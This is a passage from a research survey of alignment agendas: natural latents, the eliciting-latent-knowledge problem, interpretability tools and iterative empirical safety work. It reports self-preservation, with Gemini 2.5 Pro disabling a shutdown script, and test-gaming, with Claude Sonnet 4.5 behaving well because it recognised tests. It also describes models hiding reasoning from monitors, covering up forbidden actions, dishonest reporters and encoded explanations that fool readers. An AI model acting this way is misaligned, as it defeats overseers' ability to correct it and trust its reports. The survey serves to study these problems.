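The programme's main mathematical result so far concerns abstraction. A latent variable is something that a person or a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural for a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

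- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, the observations are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: anyone can work out the latent from any one of the observations.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 10,000 times, and then another 10,000 times. Once the bias is known, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so the bias mediates between them. Each batch alone also determines the bias to within about 0.01, so redundancy nearly holds. If every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the first batch provides about 6 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds only half a bit.

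A latent can meet one condition without the other. The full list of results from the first batch trivially mediates, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. Either batch will usually show whether the coin favours heads, but knowing this does not make the batches independent, because a coin that favours heads could land heads 60% of the time or 90%.

Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their exact motions, so beyond the temperature, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting the other. This is a fact about the gas, and it applies equally to a human observer and to any AI that can't measure every molecule perfectly.

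Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to prove a theorem about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who may explain the same observations with quite different concepts. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide some part of the world into two observations, and they assign the same probabilities to every possible combination of results.
- Alice's latent mediates between the two observations in her model, and Bob's latent mediates between them in his.

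Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that any mediating latent Bob uses determines hers if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition.

The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must contain any information that the two observations share, and Alice's latent consists of shared information because she can work it out from either observation. For the "only if" part, Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers this choice, the first observation must determine her latent. The same reasoning applies to the second observation.

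If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem means that the AI's concepts must contain any natural concept of hers, however rich or strange the rest of its concepts are. The theorem doesn't provide the translation, so somebody still has to find the AI's latents and work out which human words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

The theorem also allows for small errors in the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips and ask which side came up more often in the first batch. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the answer is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The approximate theorem then guarantees that at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain on average once the coin's bias is known.

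Small disagreements between Alice and Bob about the observations can do much more damage, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Suppose Alice believes that a channel copies a million random bits from its input to its output, while Bob believes that the output is unrelated to the input. Each allows a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that the other is right. By the standard measure Wentworth and Lorell use, Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Yet the million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice, to within about a billionth of a bit, while Bob's natural latent is empty.

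Commenters on the post questioned whether this is a flaw. Alice and Bob disagree completely about how the channel works, and one short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a subject. If it isn't a flaw, the measure of closeness may be at fault. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents that stay close when predictions do, but the bound they could prove gets weaker as the number of variables grows. The problem matters for alignment because a superhuman AI would presumably predict better than people, so the assumption of exact agreement is least likely to hold for the systems that worry Wentworth most.

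### What the programme has produced

Wentworth describes the results in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Most of them concern the physical world, which he calls the territory. One is the Telephone Theorem, which shows that information can travel over long times or distances only if the system approximately conserves it, as a gas conserves its energy. Another is the theory of natural latents, which researchers can sometimes use to divide a system into parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit, or to sort things into clusters.

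His list of what is missing is longer. The theory helps identify which information matters at a distance, but it doesn't determine how a mind should represent that information. It may pick out the variables that belong in a high-level law without giving the law. Nobody has explained why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency charts, take the same form of boxes joined by lines. There is also no general method for filling in realistic small-scale detail from a high-level summary.

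Much less is known about how a trained network comes to represent the structure of its environment. Developers would need to understand this to find an AI's concepts and retarget its search. Wentworth lists some mathematical tools that may help but says that none of them gets at the core of the problem. In 2025, he and Lorell shifted their main focus from natural latents to finding the next "foothold", work he describes as "wide open, very exploratory".

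One technical question shows how slow the work can be. Natural latents also have a looser definition, which allows a latent to contain some randomness that the observations don't fix. These stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but they give weaker guarantees about translation. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate latent of the strict kind exists too. They expected to base nearly all their later work on the subject on this result. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a fatal flaw in the proof, and attempts to repair it failed. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* includes a guess that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two.

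In August 2026 Lorell, working with language models, produced a computer-checked proof that they were right. It shows that the errors of the strict latent are at most 1,771 times those of the stochastic one, so a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees a strict latent with an error of at most about 18 bits. Other people soon used AI to lower the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2. The proof is so unreadable that Lorell did not try to present it in prose, and researchers have not yet learned much from it about why the result is true.

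Practical use has gone worse. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor that would let people change a picture by adjusting natural latents inside an image generator. The editor didn't work well, and they learned little from the failure. They came to regard the project as a major mistake.

This record is better evidence for Wentworth's view that abstraction is a hard and basic problem than for the claim that his approach will solve it. It is weak evidence about the value of more funding, because so few people have worked on the theory. Cotton-Barratt's rule favours neglected problems, but it also requires an estimate of tractability, and several years of partial results on the easier half of the problem are little basis for one.

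### Disputes about concepts and values

One commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update compares him with the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticized for leaping from a few observations to a general theory. The commenter suspects that natural latents lump together things that work differently, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", a distinction that is elementary in the study of language. Another thinks that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, since many unrelated ideas go into both. (The first admits to not having followed the work closely since the summer of 2024.)

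Wentworth and Lorell routinely test their ideas on a rigid object that they simulate in four ways, for instance as connected particles or as a grid of cells that light up where the object is. They have also used a standard model of magnetism and the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation. If abstractions really are natural, ordinary physical systems should be full of examples. But these are all tests on physical objects, and the concepts that matter most for alignment are much closer to "fairness" than to "rigid object". Apart from the work on clustering, the tests do little to answer the complaint about categories and words.

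The first commenter's more serious objection is that concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural only for minds built like human ones. Temperature is a good summary for any observer because physics wipes out the other information, but there may be no comparable reason for an AI to share a person's sense of humour. The commenter adds that what people come to value as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work, so an AI that understood their present values could still extend them differently.

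The translation theorem is a partial answer. An AI that predicts human behaviour as well as people do needs some latent to explain, for example, why the same joke makes people laugh in two different rooms. If the human concept is natural over those observations, the AI's latent must contain it, whether or not the AI finds anything funny. The theorem doesn't address how values develop. Another commenter replies that a mind like ours would make an AI more likely to have human value concepts but no easier to point at them, and that a good outcome depends on pointing it at them.

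Some critics doubt that retargeting the search is possible at all. Human values seem to be spread across habits, drives and principles, with no single place to write a new goal. A defender answers that people can plan for an imaginary goal almost as well as for their own, so their ability to plan must be fairly separate from what they want. The critics accept this for planning that lasts about ten minutes. Over years, they argue, someone whose goal had been replaced would keep asking why they were working on it, and removing that habit of questioning might ruin their ability to think. The dispute matters because Wentworth's preferred plan needs both a concept to aim at and a way of aiming, and the theory of natural latents addresses only the concept. If aiming proved impossible, better interpretability could still be useful in other plans.

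### Whether the field needs experiments

The agent foundations researcher Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (August 2025) that experiments are of little use to this kind of work, because powerful agents did not exist yet, creating one just to study it would be fatally dangerous, and current models did not show the behaviour in question. Altair also argued that researchers already know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and lack only an understanding of what follows from them. Computer science has precedents for doing the theory first. People designed general-purpose programming languages before anyone built a general-purpose computer, and physicists worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

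An anonymous critic replied that elegance is a poor guide, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. Researchers can also already study two kinds of partly agent-like systems, humans and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. The critic also wanted the theory to show which aspects of a real mind are agent-like, which seems impossible without looking at real minds.

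Another forum user, aysja, defended Altair with a list of ideas that began as thought experiments or mathematics, including relativity, information theory and the Turing machine. This user also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a simple success rate ignores how valuable the rare successes are. The critic answered that the ideas on the list were accepted only after scientists had tested them. The history of the Turing machine doesn't clearly support either side. Altair had suggested that Turing developed the theory to build better computers, but other commenters replied that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic and that the practical uses came later.

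Nate Showell compared agent foundations with string theory, which critics accuse of choosing subjects that experiments cannot test. Altair called this a misunderstanding and said the goal is a theory that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. Altair did not yet have one after more than three years, and would not be surprised if it took a few more. Cole Wyeth had used an idealized theory of learning to make a modest prediction, that language models would do fairly well, without extra training, at a very general kind of sequence prediction. An experiment appeared to confirm it, though Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

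Altair's point that there was nothing suitable to experiment on becomes less convincing as AI agents become more capable. A theory that applies to powerful agents should begin to apply, at least roughly, to systems that can pursue a goal for hours or days. A continuing lack of predictions about those systems would count against the theory more than it did in 2025.

The argument resumed in June 2026. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* says that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but acknowledges that nobody has a principled argument that the goal is impossible. A series of posts by Fernand0, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, rejects the popular compromise that the field is worthwhile but needs more contact with experiments. Fernand0 argues that if future textbooks will include a self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agency, the field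 can proceed without experiments, as mathematics does, and that if they won't, experiments cannot help because there is no such subject.

Fernand0 conflates what a finished theory would need with what researchers need to find it. A probability textbook requires no dice, but gambling problems helped mathematicians find the right definitions. Wentworth's programme depends on the compromise that Fernand0 rejects. Wentworth's test for a True Name requires experimental support as well as proof, and he thinks good engineering combines theory with trials of components. He writes that engineers in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible should have spent most of their time testing materials and learning how structures bear loads, and built the tower only near the end. The image editor was an attempt at such a trial. Wentworth had earlier reported success with a small network that generates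 handwritten digits. He later said that the editor did about as well, but that he and Lorell had set a much higher standard for it. For example, they wanted to move one person's head in a picture, not just to move anything in any natural way.

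## The case for understanding what happens inside models

Some researchers agree with Wentworth that alignment schemes share a failure point, but they think it is that nobody can tell what a trained network knows or what it aims at. Developers have to judge a network by its behaviour, and networks with very different aims can behave identically in training. A tool that revealed a network's knowledge and aims would therefore strengthen most schemes. The judge in an AI debate could check whether a debater believed its own argument. Developers who use RLHF could check whether a model gave a popular answer because it was true or because raters would like it.

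Wentworth's own plan also needs such a tool, but he expects researchers to need a theory of abstraction before they can build a reliable version. Most interpretability researchers start by studying the networks instead.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview covers eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Three have transparency tools in their titles, including a version of debate, and most of the others also rely on such tools, for example to check a model for deception during training. If nobody can build these tools, most of the eleven proposals will lack a part they need.

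In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that research into what happens inside models was urgent because AI systems might become extremely powerful before anyone understood how they worked. He called finding out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance", and wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that this was impossible.

### Two reporters with the same score

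The problem of the guarded diamond, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is a precise version of this difficulty. Christiano and colleagues posed it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to understand, so people judge only the footage.

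Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is a sensible precaution, but they don't want to depend on it. Extra cameras may not help against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The researchers would rather train a reporter to get the information from the predictor.

The reporter uses the predictor's calculations about what is happening in the vault but turns the result into answers instead of video. Developers train it on scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only clumsily, so people can answer the training questions with confidence. The developers hope the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

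To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, arrows that show which variables depend on which, and the probabilities that link them. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

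Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator. It searches the points until it finds the diamond, then looks up which of the human's categories that point belongs to. The dishonest reporter, the human simulator, ignores the predictor's other variables and works out what a person would believe from the actions and the footage alone.

Suppose people label 10,000 training scenes. If every label is correct, both reporters match all 10,000, so training does not favour the honest one, the direct translator. If people make 20 mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980, so training favours the human simulator. More careful labelling can at best restore the tie. If training produces a human simulator, an AI that searches for plans about which the reporter gives reassuring answers will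 again find plans that fool people.

### Why the Alignment Research Center chose this target

The questions in ELK are deliberately modest, such as whether a camera shows the real room. That is a fact about the outside world, which people can understand without a theory of deception or human values. Yet Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to even very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable objective for a very powerful AI. Debate and similar schemes also seem to depend on ELK, so progress on it should help whichever scheme developers choose.

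Christiano and colleagues' game between a builder and a breaker sets a worst-case standard, since one plausible counterexample defeats a strategy, however unlikely it is. This standard lets researchers reject a strategy without training a model. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real network to reason entirely with a tidy Bayes net, but they think parts of the network might reason similarly. They also see no reason why a messier network would make honesty easier to train.

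ARC invited outsiders to play this game for prizes. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which is that developers could reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers change with that state, while a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who watched some footage would think there was a 2% chance that the diamond was fake. The reporter could use the state to answer "fake" about 2% of the time, regardless of whether the diamond is really there. This would make its answers sensitive to the state but no more honest. If honest translation is slow and complicated, this trick may also be simpler for a network to learn.

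The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes ELK as unsolved in the worst case. For every strategy the researchers had thought of, they could describe a model that would give clearly bad answers despite having the information to give better ones, though they said such situations "may or may not come up in practice". In 2021 they had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress or see clearly why the problem was hard. ARC later moved towards the more mathematical question of how to write a formal explanation of a network's behaviour.

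A counterexample of this kind shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that training would usually produce a dishonest reporter. A developer who needs a tool soon may prefer one that usually works. But the developer can't measure how often it works in the cases that matter most, because people don't know the right answer in those cases.

### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is a more direct approach. It originally aimed to reverse-engineer a network by identifying its parts and working out how they produce its behaviour. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each neuron contributes one number. Anyone who runs the model can see all of these numbers, but they aren't labelled.

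Researchers first looked for neurons that each represented one concept, but many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they represented several unrelated concepts. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of interpretability research, includes work on toy models small enough to show exactly how this can arise.

A simple explanation is that networks represent concepts with combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so using pairs has no advantage here. But 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs, so a network that used pairs could represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The pairs become ambiguous when several concepts are active at once. For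 example, all three neurons fire for "cat" and "chair" together, and also for "cat" and "bread". The arrangement therefore works well only if few concepts are active at a time.

Sparse autoencoders exploit this condition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that translates the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. The entries in the longer list are also called latents, though they need not meet the conditions for a natural latent. In one common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

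‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

In this formula, x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes each active latent. The first term keeps x̂ close to x, and the second keeps the number of active latents small. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each latent and try to name the concept it stands for. In 2023 this method gave encouraging results on a 512-neuron model, including a latent that seemed to stand for God.

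Larger models proved harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that latents with clear labels turned out to be vague. A latent labeled "God", for example, might activate on anything solemn, or on text with no obvious connection to religion.

Researchers also had no correct map to compare the results with, so they relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how easily people or language models could explain its latents, both of which can mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe an autoencoder in which most latents each stand for one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable latents carry all the important information. If 1,000 of its 100,000 latents were unreadable, 99% would have clear meanings,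 but the map would still explain almost nothing.

### A comparison with simpler tools

Smith and colleagues therefore judged sparse autoencoders by whether they helped with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations.

The competing tool was a linear probe, one of the simplest methods in the field. Researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless requests, then find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that used only a few meaningful latents should pick up the concept of harm and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe with access to every activation might learn those patterns too.

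They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples from one of Google's Gemma 2 models. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used 3,850 examples from different collections, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

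The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. This score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so the probe got about one unfamiliar pair in a thousand wrong. No single autoencoder latent could fit even the training examples. A detector that combined about 20 latents fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on real conversations closed only about half the gap.

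Another test suggested that the autoencoders were losing information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 if the autoencoder had the extra training.

These results don't show why the autoencoders failed. They may learn blurred or incomplete versions of the model's concepts, which better training could fix. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and then even a perfect autoencoder would do badly with 20 latents. This second possibility resembles Wentworth's complaint about researchers who choose their own units, except that here researchers may have chosen an awkward concept to look for.

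The autoencoders did help in one way. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and this revealed that the original harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected the data before the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well, so the final scores somewhat understate what the autoencoders contributed. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also detect such accidental patterns. (Two of their co-authors also worked on the Google study, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

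The linear probe's success is also relevant to ELK, because a probe is a very small reporter. People train it on cases they can label and hope it will work on different ones. This probe did so almost perfectly, which is evidence that information inside a model can be easy to extract. But the researchers knew the right answer for all 3,850 test examples, and ELK is about cases where nobody knows the answer.

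### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In December 2025 the same team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team thought ambitious work, its own and other people's, had made too little progress, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. Another reason was that models had become capable enough for researchers to directly study problems that had once been hypothetical.

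The team now starts each project with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a proxy task, which can be measured on current models and should track progress towards that goal. One proxy task is to find the hidden aim of a model that other researchers have trained to have one. Another is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail.

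In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda says the team he led spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. He says he learned little in the first half of the year because a better reconstruction score did not show whether the technique was useful. When the team tried practical tasks, it found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A similar simple method, subtracting one pattern of activity from another, had recently helped Anthropic test a model that recognized its safety tests.

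The team's study of a model that resisted shutdown shows how far the team had moved from reverse-engineering. Researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its activations.

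### Whether proxy tasks abandon the original aim

Critics object that this gives up what made interpretability a priority. Researchers hoped to understand a model well enough to be sure it was not deceiving them, whichever scheme had produced it. Success on a list of present-day tasks doesn't provide that assurance. The most important discoveries may also come from open-ended curiosity, and scientists starting such work often can't predict its uses.

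Google DeepMind's team agrees that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But the team thinks such work is already over-represented because many researchers find it the most appealing, so an additional researcher should usually choose something more practical. It allows curiosity-driven work in its own projects but recommends a time limit, often two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that shows they have found something real. They can extend the limit if they do so deliberately. The team also says it will welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse-engineering if the method demonstrably works.

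The team also recognizes that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that notices only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to look constantly for ways a method could succeed at a task without achieving its goal, and to replace the task when they find one.

Interpretability research's best answer to the objection is to run tests with planted goals, in which one group of researchers knows the goal and another has to find it. These tests directly measure how well researchers understand a model, and the correct answer doesn't depend on a human judging a situation that humans can't follow. The remaining weakness is that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training, or may take a different form inside the network.

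### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the most direct attempt so far to read a model's thoughts, and its method has done fairly well on such a test. The method has the same basic structure as a sparse autoencoder but uses ordinary language in place of latents.

One method for interpreting a language model's activations uses three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Developers train the second and third copies together and reward them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. When Claude completes a rhyming couplet, for example, the explanations show that it plans a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it begins the line.

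Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to discover the motivation without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded only 12–15% of the time with the written explanations, compared with less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools.

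Anthropic has also used the method before releasing new models. On 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the explanations suggested that Claude recognized it was being tested. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The explanations can be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by reading the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

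The method's other limit is the computation it needs, since it generates hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it explains. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining one activation for every token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to apply the method to every token of a long transcript or to use it to monitor a model throughout training.

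The reward is interesting for ELK because it does not depend on human answers. A system that only guessed what people would believe would do badly if the activation contained other information, since the third copy could not rebuild the activation from the text. But the reward requires only that the third copy can decode the text. In principle, an explanation could describe a safe diamond and indicate the tampering through an odd choice of words that the third copy would understand but a human reader would not. The ARC researchers would count this as a counterexample. Even if it is unlikely, it shows that an accurate reconstruction does not prove the explanation is honest.

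Tools that need less computation provide less detail. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It measures how small changes in an activation affect later stages of the calculation and averages the result over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it after finding that some positions add mostly noise to the average. They sort the activations into clusters, make a separate calculation for each and largely discard the clusters that give poor readings. Their version better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

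### Anthropic's change of priority

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to Google's. For years it had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how these produce behaviour. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

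Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to base monitoring systems on it. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The need to understand what happens inside models is also growing. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to notice problems, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking when they did so.

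The two announcements are therefore only partial evidence that full understanding is too hard. A team with rare skills may put off a long project because those skills have become more useful elsewhere, even if its view of the project hasn't changed. The simple q·s model leaves out this drawback of foundational work. As AI systems become more capable and cause more trouble, the researchers best qualified to work on a shared problem face more urgent demands on their time.

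Tens of millions of dollars went into mechanistic interpretability, and Google's team spent most of a year on a technique that it came to regard as one useful tool among many. Much of the waste occurred because researchers lacked good measures of progress. Agent foundations researchers face the same danger, and they have fewer practical tasks that could reveal a mistake.

But the partial results were useful. Linear probes can monitor for harmful requests with little compute, and written explanations helped auditors find hidden motives. In the probability model, a scheme that needs only a partial solution to the shared problem now has a better chance than it did in 2023, while one that needs proof that a model isn't deceiving anyone has gained much less.

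### Renewed hope for full reverse-engineering

Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published evidence that researchers may have given up too early on understanding individual neurons. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one central meaning, and that people missed it because they had poor tools and described neurons with lists of nouns.

A standard example in the field was a neuron in an image model that responded both to animal faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. As evidence, the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI and a random sample of 500, he now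 estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

The figures for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, are higher still. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. When a neuron has several meanings, he thinks they usually developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, a network's neurons may be good units of analysis, contrary to Wentworth's suspicion that researchers chose them for convenience.

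Cammarata also reverses the argument for proxy tasks by suggesting that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching an unmapped one for something as vague as deception. Each neuron that researchers understand limits the possible explanations for its neighbours, as in a crossword. He calls the more ambitious version of his claim highly speculative.

The commentator Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work an important advance but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. With a sample of 500, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The greater uncertainty is over what counts as a single meaning, because a broad enough label can cover almost any collection of examples. Predictions such as the one about pool tables are a good safeguard against this, provided the researcher makes them before looking.

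Nanda doubts that even a correct label for every neuron would be enough. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that responds to socks. Researchers would still need to learn how neurons work together, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs and vastly more larger combinations. They could test Cammarata's approach on the audit Anthropic used for its written explanations. If a map of the neurons is as informative as he hopes, researchers should be able to use it to find the hidden motivation in far more than 15% of attempts.

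## The case for iterative empirical research

Researchers who favour iterative empirical work test and repair alignment methods on existing models. They can accept that the obstacles Soares and Wentworth describe may be real, but they doubt anyone can describe such an obstacle correctly before encountering some version of it. They also think many partial improvements could make AI much safer, even if nobody finds a complete solution.

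### Learning what the problem is

An abstract claim that every alignment scheme fails at the same point is a prediction about systems that nobody has built. If it is slightly wrong, researchers may spend years on a problem that never arises in the form they expected.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a real model can sharpen an abstract worry. Google DeepMind recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. (The pattern might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused some of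 the rise. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but recommends checking for it.)

People had long worried that an AI might behave well only while somebody was testing it. The real case showed that this could happen in a commercial model, that one pair of prompts was enough to locate the model's recognition that it was being tested, and that suppressing that recognition could partly repair the test. Nobody could have deduced these facts from the worry alone.

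Google DeepMind's team thinks research with quick feedback makes faster progress even if powerful AI is 20 years away, because long projects usually break down into shorter steps. It also expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. If they don't, much of what researchers learn now may not carry over. But the team says it is also hard to know which theoretical work would carry over. Researchers can already imitate some features of future systems. For example, to study an AI whose answers people can't judge, researchers can agree not to look at a current model's answers and show them only to a weaker model.

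An early experiment of this sort studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult tasks. These people did substantially better than the model alone or people without help. The result suggested that researchers could study scalable oversight without waiting for superhuman AI, although an unreliable assistant is much easier to work with than a deceptive one.

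AI provides the best precedent for this approach. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable technology usually comes from scientific understanding, whereas modern AI has advanced mostly through large experiments and benchmark scores. If people could make AI capable without knowing why it works, perhaps they can make it safe in the same way.

Nguyen also notes that deep learning has few theories that extrapolate as well as those in physics. The same theory of gravity explains a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, but deep learning researchers often revise their conclusions about which algorithm is best when they change the experimental setting. This weakness matters more for safety than for capability. A company whose new model does badly on a benchmark can try again, while developers of a superhuman AI need to know how a method will behave beyond the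 range in which anyone has tested it.

There may be no good theory of intelligence to find. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one reader argues that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory of it will need wildly unrealistic assumptions. A respondent answers that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, but accepts that some subjects have stayed messy and that nobody can yet tell which kind intelligence is. Iterative research can produce something useful in either case.

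### Reducing a risk without removing it

Partial progress can buy time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, consider a world in which people have to keep control of AI again and again, and a single failure is permanent. If the chance of failure in each period is p, the chance of still being in control after n periods is

(1 − p)ⁿ

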